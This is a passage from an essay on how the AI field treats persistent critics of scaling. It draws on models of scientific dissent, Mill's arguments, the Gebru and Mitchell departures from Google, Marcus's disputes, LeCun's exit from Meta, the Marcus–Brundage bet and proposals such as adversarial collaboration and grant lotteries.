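In another run, half the agents measured the gas that burning things absorbed, and half measured changes in weight. Oxygen was the right theory, but only the weight measurements clearly supported it. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly their evidence supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Something similar could happen in AI, where some researchers mostly see models prove theorems and others mostly see robots fail to tidy a kitchen, so they may need to share track records as well as predictions.

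### Why the models can't say how many critics scaling needs

In all these models, a minority helps its field by doing research. People raise B's chances by working on it, and a stubborn doctor helps by treating patients and reporting the results. Someone who only writes essays against A adds nothing, partly because the models have no role for a critic who finds a mistake in the majority's evidence. Yet the critics who noticed that Apple's researchers had given AI systems unsolvable puzzles were useful without building anything. So the models give a good reason to value LeCun's work on world models, or the tests by Chollet and Kambhampati, but they don't show that argument alone is worthless.

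They also support Lakatos's view that a holdout should admit to being behind. A minority that responds slowly to evidence can protect a field from a hasty mistake, but one that no evidence could persuade will keep using people and money after the question is settled.

Nobody can use these models to calculate the right number of scaling critics, because nobody knows the curves. In the invented example, the best number of people on B is 7 if its ceiling is 10%, 17 if it is 30%, and 29 if it is 60%. Informed people disagree about LeCun's chances by at least as much as these ceilings differ.

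Computing power is an even bigger difficulty. The example treats everyone as equally expensive, but training a leading LLM costs vastly more than trying out an idea on four graphics chips. Suppose that the field has a fixed budget, enough for 100 researchers on A, and that B's researchers may cost more or less than A's:

| Cost of a researcher on B, compared with A | Best number on B | Share of the budget for B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
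|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 1 | 10% | 67.2% |
| The same | 17 | 17% | 72.7% |
| One tenth as much | about 70 | 7% | 75.4% |

The best size for the minority ranges from one person to about seventy, although B is equally promising in every row. When B is cheap, the field should put a great many people on it and still spend 93% of its money on A. A large gap in spending between scaling and its rivals therefore does not by itself show that the rivals get too little. Some rivals are also expensive. A world model that needs a billion dollars' worth of data and computers before it shows any promise is like an approach that needs a critical mass, and a hundred small grants would not replace one large investment.

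It is also unclear whom to count. In the models, each person counts toward the approach they work on, regardless of what they believe. An engineer who doubts that scaling will lead to AGI but spends their days training larger LLMs counts toward A. Most of the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would be enough may have been working on something else entirely. The critics who do build alternatives are pursuing several approaches, each with its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

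Zollman's model also requires researchers to share what they find. University researchers usually publish, but the companies that can afford the largest experiments keep many of their results private. If one of them tries a rival approach and it fails, another company may spend just as much money to learn the same thing.

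## What a field loses by shutting critics out

Kitcher's and Zollman's models have no role for a critic who only argues, so nobody can use them to work out what a field loses by ignoring one. The loss also depends on what "ignoring" means. Harold Jeffreys rejected a claim when he calculated that Wegener's forces were too weak to move a continent. A physicist who throws away the twentieth letter about perpetual motion unread declines to spend time on a claim. The MIT researchers who would not be seen having lunch with Dreyfus excluded a person. People often do one of these without the others. Papert studied Dreyfus's claims closely enough to write a long reply, while Meta rejected LeCun's view of LLMs and went on employing him for years.

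### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons for hearing people who are probably wrong in *On Liberty* (1859). His argument against silencing an opinion has four steps:

1. The opinion may be true. Anyone who suppresses it is claiming to be infallible.
2. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks.
3. If it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the accepted view will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
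4. In time they may also forget what the accepted view means, and repeat it without letting it affect what they do.

Steps 1 and 2 matter only if the critic might be right about something. In steps 3 and 4, Mill makes the more surprising claim that silencing critics does harm even if they are wrong about everything. For example, a student who has only ever heard that scaling works may not know that the power law describes prediction error, not skills. A critic who keeps attacking the law gives someone a reason to explain the difference.

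Mill accepted that people have to act on their best judgement, and that they may presume an opinion true if nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity. He objected to assuming an opinion true in order to prevent its refutation. He added that people could not be as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been free to question it.

The main objection is that researchers don't have time to answer every critic. If a careful reply takes a day, a critic who posts three times a week could use up most of a researcher's working time. Mill's argument doesn't require a reply to every critic, because he was writing against silencing people, and declining to reply doesn't silence anyone. Steps 3 and 4 require only that somebody keeps explaining the reasons, which can be done in a good textbook. An old argument therefore needs a new answer only when the evidence changes. The risk is that nobody rechecks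 the old answer. From 1954 until the early 1980s, for example, doctors could dismiss the bacterial theory of ulcers by citing Palmer's study, even though his stain was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria.

A field that excludes its critics could miss errors that only an opponent would look for, and it could lose talented people, including some who never join. The majority could stop testing its own beliefs. Critics with nowhere else to go could turn to audiences that reward polemic. The evidence on missed errors comes mostly from single cases, such as the unsolvable puzzles that critics found in Apple's paper. Researchers have studied some of the other losses more systematically.

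### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Of the 12,935 leading life scientists they studied, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years, they used a program to find other papers on the same subject, and treated each set as a small subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

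| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |
| By everyone else, counting only the least-cited quarter | about −3%, which could be chance |

The changes are relative because output was declining in both groups as topics went out of fashion. If people who had never worked with the star published 6.0 papers a year in a typical comparison subfield, they published about 6.5 in one that had lost its star. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its usual questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

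The stars had rarely been in a position to keep anyone out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Newcomers apparently stayed away because they saw little promise in competing with a famous specialist. The increase was larger after the deaths of more eminent stars. Among these eminent stars, the increase disappeared when the star's collaborators had recently sat on grant panels, though Azoulay and colleagues present this only as a correlation.

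This is good evidence that a field can lose contributors without anyone excluding them. It is weaker evidence about critics, since most of the newcomers were not dissenters and their papers did not overturn what the subfield believed. Science as a whole did not clearly gain, because the newcomers published no more in total than before and so had moved their effort from other topics.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that need very expensive equipment, and say it is an open question whether the results hold in industry. Both warnings apply to the largest AI models, because newcomers would still lack a data centre after a famous researcher died or retired. The results may carry over better to cheap AI research, such as the ARC entries that ran on four graphics chips, where a young researcher's main worry may well be what established researchers will think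 of the idea.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should invent some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He also thought people needed to hear arguments from those who actually believed them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a dissenter's sincerity makes a difference and describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

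In the first experiment, each participant discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive with what appeared to be three other people on a computer. Every participant favoured a low amount. The other three people's messages were scripted. Two always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, appeared to argue sincerely for a high amount, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Both kinds of dissenter used exactly the same arguments, word for word.

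Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while participants facing a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

The second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) published as *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One advocate kept her real opinion to herself, one was known to disagree with her argument, and one was known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more and better solutions. Even an advocate who believed her argument had no such effect once the others knew she had been assigned the role.

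Other experiments mostly agree. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop people looking only for information that supported their choice. But Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. So a devil's advocate may be useful in addition to real disagreement, if not as a substitute for it.

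Nemeth concludes that dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is wrong, which supports Mill's third step. But she measured what people thought shortly after they first met a calm dissenter. AI researchers have heard some of the same objections from Marcus since the 1990s, and the two sides have often insulted each other. Nobody has tested whether an argument still stimulates thought after people have heard it many times.

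AI companies employ assigned critics, called red teams, to make their models misbehave. Sincerity hardly matters in that job, because a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a poison has found a fault, whatever the tester believes about AI. Sincerity probably matters more when critics ask whether the whole approach is mistaken, since no single demonstration can settle that. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz's interview with Nemeth, describes an investment firm whose staff must spend several days writing out why a purchase they have already chosen would be a mistake. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get.

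### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, announced that the company had forced her out. She and Google had been in conflict over a draft of the "stochastic parrots" paper. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft warned of "misdirected research effort" as well as pollution and prejudice. It argued that work on ever larger language models was taking effort away from models that might achieve understanding or could learn from smaller and better datasets.

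Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails in which Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, give very different accounts.

| | Gebru | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Review | More than 30 researchers had received the draft, and policy staff had known about it before she wrote it | Reviewers received it one day before the deadline, when the rule was two weeks |
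| Objections | Managers ordered her to retract it and would not say who had objected | It ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased |
| Departure | Google fired her | She set conditions for staying, and Google accepted her resignation |

The two accounts of Gebru's departure can be reconciled. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) that she had told a vice president she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper. Google ended her employment at once. It also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody would act on them, so the dispute was about more than language models.

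Dean's objection to the literature review was unusual. The draft had 128 references, including some to the kind of work he said was missing, and another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, not for the quality of their literature reviews. But Dean had a point about the environmental figures. The draft repeated a 2019 estimate that one elaborate way of designing and training a model would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 Dean and several colleagues calculated that the real figure had been about 3.2 tonnes. Their published calculation helped other researchers far more than the confidential feedback had.

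Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. A source told Axios that she had been searching for evidence to support Gebru's discrimination complaints (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Both accounts could be true. A colleague, Alex Hanna, accused Google of a "smear campaign" against the two women (Capacity Media, *Questions raised as Google fires ethical AI team founder*).

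Google lost other people too. AI News (2021) reports that David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years over Gebru's departure. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, left in April, though *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports only that he wanted to pursue other opportunities. Some outside researchers responded by refusing to review Google's papers, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). This was also a form of exclusion, and it hurt error-checking because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than anyone else.

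The field lost less than Google did. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most famous in AI. Gebru founded her own research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. It is harder to measure the loss of work that other employees decided not to attempt. Bender feared a "chilling effect", and the published paper shows at least some sign of one. It has four names on it, one of them the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note that some of its seven authors had to remove their names at their employer's request.

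### Marcus and his audience

Marcus has said that "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" nearly ended his career. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he writes that no other essay of his drew ridicule from so many famous people, including Sam Altman, LeCun and Elon Musk. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says that he writes what he believes "often at great personal cost", but just before that he lists six books, praise from Forbes and the New Yorker, and his testimony to the US Senate. The magazine of the main professional society for computing has since interviewed him as "one of the best-known skeptics" of generative AI (Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*).

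So Marcus kept his public audience despite the ridicule. He may have lost collaborators or research money because of it, which outsiders cannot see, and fame is a poor substitute for having AI researchers examine his arguments. Altman didn't examine them in June 2025. Wilkins recounts in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Altman wrote that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest", and pointed to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of happy users. Marcus had been disputing Altman's promises about superintelligence, and the number of users is no answer to that. But Marcus had begun the exchange by comparing Altman to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors.

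Insults of this kind can bring rewards. In 2021 William Brady and colleagues at Yale analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, and found that those who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. A critic who depends on newsletter subscribers faces similar rewards. When Marcus wrote that a journalist would invite him onto his podcast if the journalist "had balls", a reader thanked Marcus for "doing God's work". It is much less clear that exclusion made him more insulting. He was already combative while he had a university post, and executives with large platforms write in the same style.

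### The dispute over Casey Newton's two camps

The journalist was Casey Newton, who had just published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024). He divided critics into people who think AI is "fake and sucks" and people who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. His evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a list of practical uses, from detecting scams to restoring a patient's lost voice. He also noted that GPT-4 could answer the questions Marcus had used to expose flaws in GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that skeptics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers raised the ceiling.

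The replies came within days. Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, counted at least nine kinds of AI skeptic, as Willison (2024) notes in *11th December 2024*. The technology critic Paris Marx pointed out in *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* (Disconnect) that AI can be both bad at its job and dangerous. He also recalled that Newton had regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, about which the skeptics had been right. Marcus objected in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that he had never denied the gains, only that they were continuing at the same pace.

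Newton's critics were right to object to his categories. He concedes in his essay that Marcus doesn't say AI is fake, "exactly", and quotes him as certain that it will improve. When one label covers nine positions, readers can answer the weakest and feel they have answered them all. But Newton did not shut Marcus out. He emailed him for comment, printed his replies and agreed with him that AI needs its own regulator.

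Newton was also more accurate about what would happen next. Marcus argued that progress was slowing, citing eighteen months of small improvements, including a rise from 34.3 to 35.1 on one benchmark. Later that month, OpenAI reported o3's results on Chollet's puzzles, and within two years AI models were solving research-level problems in mathematics. Marcus was right that adding data and computing power was yielding less than before, but this was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

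### LeCun's departure from Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after twelve years, the first five as head of its AI research laboratory and the rest as chief AI scientist. In *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, Smith (2025) links his exit to Meta's turn toward more powerful LLMs under a new chief AI officer. LeCun said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI, and that anyone who wanted to do his kind of research had to leave the Valley. He based his company in Paris and soon raised about $1 billion.

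Meta lost LeCun, a Turing Award winner, and his project, though Meta and his new company planned a partnership. The field has not obviously lost anything. LeCun's company is devoted entirely to world models, with money that Meta might have spent on something else. In Kitcher's terms, he has moved from an organisation working mostly on A to one working only on B. AI research would be worse off if his company published less than his laboratory at Meta did, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

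LeCun's case is weak evidence of how the field treats critics in general, because very few of them could raise $1 billion on their reputation. A doctoral student with the same doubts about LLMs might change topic without anyone reporting it. LeCun is also the kind of star whom Azoulay and colleagues studied, so newcomers with a different idea about world models may hesitate to compete with him.

### When disbelief delays preparation

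Newton's more serious charge was that people who dismiss AI's abilities get in the way of preparing for them. He cited Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks on its systems had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months. The figure covers all attempts, so it doesn't show how many involved AI, but the general concern is reasonable.

Disbelief can be expensive when it stops officials from preparing. Suppose that preparing for a new ability costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm if the ability arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the ability arriving is above 10%. Officials who think the chance is 30% will prepare, but not if a critic persuades them that it is 5%. If 30% was correct, they save $1 million but suffer an average of $3 million in preventable harm, a net loss of $2 million. If 5% was correct and they had prepared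 anyway, they would have spent $1 million to prevent an average of $500,000 in harm.

| Harm that preparation would prevent | Average loss from wrongly doing nothing | Average loss from wrongly preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 units | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Unjustified doubt is the worse mistake when the possible harm is large compared with the effort of preparing for it, and unjustified confidence is worse when the harm is smaller, as in the second row. Marcus opened *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* with an example of unjustified confidence, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022, and would have been short of them if medical schools had followed his advice.

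Doubt about AI's abilities does not always lead to inaction. Marcus told the Senate that AI needed regulation, and he has argued for it partly because the systems are unreliable. A government that took his advice on regulation and ignored his forecasts would have been better prepared for 2026 than one that believed his forecasts and ignored his advice. The harm Newton described comes from decision-makers believing a mistaken critic, not from researchers listening to one. Keeping such a critic out of conferences would do little to prevent that harm, since politicians and company boards mostly get their opinions about AI elsewhere.

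## How AI researchers could treat persistent critics

An AI researcher has to decide whether to believe a persistent critic's claim and whether to spend time on it. A funder has to decide whether to pay for the critic's research. Three simple policies could guide these decisions, and each has a good argument for it and a counterexample.

### Three policies

The most obvious policy is to weigh critics by their past accuracy. Nobody can check every argument, and someone who has been right about hard questions is a better guide than someone who hasn't. The policy has to give little credit for easy predictions, though. One way to do that is to compare the probability p that a person gave to what actually happened with the probability q that others gave it:

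gain = log₂(p / q).

A forecast can be scored by dividing the probability it gave to what happened by the probability others gave, then taking the base-2 logarithm. A forecaster who was 99% sure that copyright lawsuits would continue, when everyone else was 98% sure, gains about 0.01. The AI experts who gave a machine an 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 gain 1.9 over the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, but those that only said something would continue would add almost nothing to his score.

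Even a fairly scored track record can mislead when the subject changes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated the progress most, along with the general public. The heads of AI companies, who had products to sell, were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had weighted these groups by past accuracy would have trusted the superforecasters over the company heads, whose forecasts were closer.

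A field could instead protect minority approaches regardless of how accurate their supporters have been. An approach that few people have tried has no record to judge, and CIFAR's small grants kept neural-network researchers in contact when their results looked poor. But this policy would give nobody a reason to stop a project that keeps falling short, as Cyc did. Cyc was worth trying when Douglas Lenat began it in 1984. He wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write down everyday facts as logical statements, and he hoped that within about ten years it would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Military agencies and commercial customers kept paying, and by the time he died in 2023 it held tens of millions of statements and had cost about $200 million, by the writer Yuxi Liu's estimate. It never learned to read in the way he had hoped, while LLMs learned much of the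 same knowledge from text.

The remaining policy is to judge each claim and ignore who makes it. AI researchers who followed it would not have avoided eating lunch with Dreyfus, and they would not accept a bad idea because someone famous proposed it. But Thabo Mbeki in effect followed it when he took a magistrate's article about AIDS seriously. An AIDS researcher could safely have ignored who wrote the article, because she knew the data on people with haemophilia. A politician who doesn't know the data can't easily tell a good argument from a bad one, so the author's expertise is some of the best evidence he has.

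The policies fail in these cases because people apply them to the wrong decisions. Specialists who know the evidence can judge a claim without asking who made it. Everyone else needs to know the critic's track record, preferably on similar questions, and so do specialists when nobody can test a forecast yet. Past accuracy matters least to a funder choosing cheap research to support, as long as the funder decides in advance when the support will end.

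### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A bet creates a record of each side's prediction that neither can change later. On 30 December 2024, Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

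Judges acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion, and can take months if necessary. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges will consider what is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it.

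Several of the tasks come from a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), that offer required AI to do only three things from a list of five that included working as a cook. The later bet leaves out physical tasks and adds books, screenplays and discoveries at the level of the most gifted people.

| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
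| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes | Not shown |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality without false statements | Unclear, because it depends on reliability |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close: near-perfect scores, but on small games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible, since a program can look up every citation |
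| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Size met, "bug-free" unmet |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Matter of taste, probably unmet |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Matter of taste |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| 10. Translate published proofs into checkable form | Close, but unmet |

The best evidence on films comes from *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026), which contains more than 6,300 questions about 94 recent films. To answer one about how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine*, a viewer must connect scenes 83 minutes apart. The best model without the screenplay recalled barely half as many of the required points as a model that had it. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), a survey of video research, also reports that models have trouble following characters from scene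 to scene. But Shaar and colleagues tested only open models, which are some months behind the best commercial ones, and their questions are harder than "what was the plot twist?"

*2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass the test on novels by the end of 2025. Calling the software test "unmet" understates AI's progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked programming jobs that would take a person years. It forecasts 90% reliability only for jobs that would take a person hours or days, so a system that often writes a huge program correctly can still fail a test that allows no bugs.

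The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas whose background is already in formal libraries or could easily be added. AI has to translate all 20 correctly. In June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) reported translating the main theorems of seven research papers and finding a gap in one published proof. In November, *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported translating 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. Every project passed Lean's checks, but human experts found that 21 of the 494 translated statements did not match the originals. In one, the system had assumed key facts that it was supposed to prove. Lean can't catch such errors because it checks whether a proof supports a statement, not whether the statement matches the paper.

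Thirteen of the 20 papers had no errors. If a system has a 65% chance of translating each paper perfectly, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.65²⁰, or about 1 in 5,500. To have a 50% chance of a perfect score, it would need a 96.6% chance on each paper. However, Bai and colleagues spent far less than the bet allows, and a developer could use the rest of the budget to check the translations.

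No measurement will settle the tasks about books and discoveries. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed a test of leaving a mystery unresolved less than 8% of the time, perhaps because developers train assistants to clear up uncertainty. A model trained for fiction passed 32.2% of the time, which is still too low to suggest it could win a Pulitzer. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis for months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The judges will have to decide how much human help is "little" and whether a proof can shift a paradigm.

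In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (September 2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That was too low even then, unless "solved" means that no judge could object. Still, Brundage is behind. Even if AI manages all of the first six tasks, he needs two of the last four. The proofs are the most likely of those, so he would probably also have to persuade the judges to accept a book, a screenplay or a discovery.

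An early forecast by 54 people in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, but it is a weak guide to his chances now. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that one week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### What the odds reveal

Brundage put up ten times as much as Marcus. If p is his probability that AI will do eight tasks, and he cares only about money reaching the charity he prefers, the bet was worth taking when

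2,000p > 20,000(1 − p),

which means that p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus only had to think that his own chance of winning was above 1/11, or 9%. Someone who was 80% sure that AI would do eight tasks should have taken his side, and so should someone who thought it impossible. The odds therefore show that Brundage was very confident and leave Marcus's confidence almost unknown, as the two men warn in a note.

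They also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. The thresholds stay the same because Brundage is risking control of his $20,000 for a chance to direct all $22,000.

Litt, a skeptic, made a bet that did show how confident he was. In March 2025 he staked $750 against $250 from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. At those odds he had to be at least 75% sure. He conceded in August 2026, before any such paper existed, because he expected one very soon. Other skeptics can learn more from his explanation of what he got wrong than from the $750. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he says he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, models became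 very good at a small part of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman ones.

The wording of a bet can also fail to match what people meant to bet on. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), defined a crash by revenue, with conditions such as OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, so the steep fall in AI shares in November 2026 didn't count. And a bet needs two willing people. Gary Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk $1 million and got no reply.

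### Opponents who design a test together

A bet can show who was right about an outcome, but usually not why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted opponents to work out the reasons together instead of practicing "angry science", in which researchers exchange critiques and replies to score points. In 2001 he, Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers published a protocol for what he called adversarial collaboration. Opponents agree on an experiment and a neutral arbiter. Before seeing any data, they say which results would change their minds and how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter keeps a record.

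The method worked well in a dispute about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data with Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth of people and continued to rise for the rest.

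The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a larger scale to test two theories of consciousness, and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and the network that matters is mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the study, and researchers committed to neither ran it. They showed 256 people clear images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and recorded brain activity in three ways.

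| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what the person sees? | At the front as well as the back | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | The kind of image in both, but which way it faced only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | Lasting activity at the back, and mostly no burst when it vanished |
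| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Some brief synchrony between front and back, none lasting at the back |

Both theories failed predictions that their own supporters had approved and publicly registered before the data came in. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain and suggested that the recordings were too sparse to pick up the missing synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of the workspace theory, answered that participants may have paid little attention to the moment when an image vanished. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly to protest against news coverage that treated it as a leading theory.

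Kahneman noticed that people become much cleverer when they need to explain away a result. Onlookers benefit most, because they can see which predictions failed and which explanations came afterwards.

A joint test of scaling would first have to separate size from method. The two sides could agree on one training recipe, including RLVR, and use it with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power. The tasks would have to be new and include open-ended work, such as inventing a training method, with human researchers for comparison. Judges would score the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Each side would also write down the success rates it expected, as in this invented example:

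| Computing power | Advocate of scaling expects | Critic expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 100 | 40% | 14% |

A result of 38% at the largest size would count heavily against the critic, and 15% would count heavily against the advocate. A result of 27% would count against both, so they should agree beforehand on what to conclude from it. This design suits a critic who thinks open-ended work will not improve with scale. LeCun and Marcus would need head-to-head tests of their own designs instead. An advocate could still object that the important abilities appear only in models that a handful of companies can afford to train, and only those companies could answer that objection.

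### Public money and computing power

Many rival approaches need more computing power than a university can buy. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets academics apply for computing time contributed by agencies and companies. It has supported several hundred projects. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. Both let more people do AI research, but neither is specifically for unpopular approaches, and the experts who review applications mostly favor the dominant one.

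One remedy is a partial lottery, which the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% approved of a lottery for these grants, which fund risky ideas, but only 40% approved of one for other kinds of grants. No one yet knows whether the lottery finds better ideas than reviewers do.

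An AI funder could reserve a few percent of its computing time for such a lottery. Winners would start with a small amount and get more only if they met a target they had set themselves. This would suit ideas that need only a little computing time to produce a first result, but not ideas that need a lot, such as world models. The targets would help guard against another project like Cyc.

### How often to answer the same argument

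In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. It had received many such submissions, and all were wrong. The decision was sound, although mathematicians did not prove that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882.

The academy could also be confidently wrong. Three years earlier, a committee that included Lavoisier had examined a stone that people said they had seen fall from the sky, and concluded that it was an ordinary rock. If the academy had added falling stones to its list, it might have ignored the next report. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate. His report convinced most of his colleagues.

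AI researchers could adopt the academy's rule but add a condition for reopening a question. Someone would publish one careful answer to an argument, and others would refer to it until a critic brought newer evidence or found a mistake in the answer. Researchers wouldn't need to reply again each time Marcus wrote that LLMs make things up, but they would need to respond to a measurement showing that the newest models do so more often. Someone should also recheck the published answers every few years.

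### What critics owe in return

Critics who want a hearing like this should say when their predictions will come true. In his list for 2026, Marcus predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so it is hard to say when the prediction would have failed. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which anyone can check.

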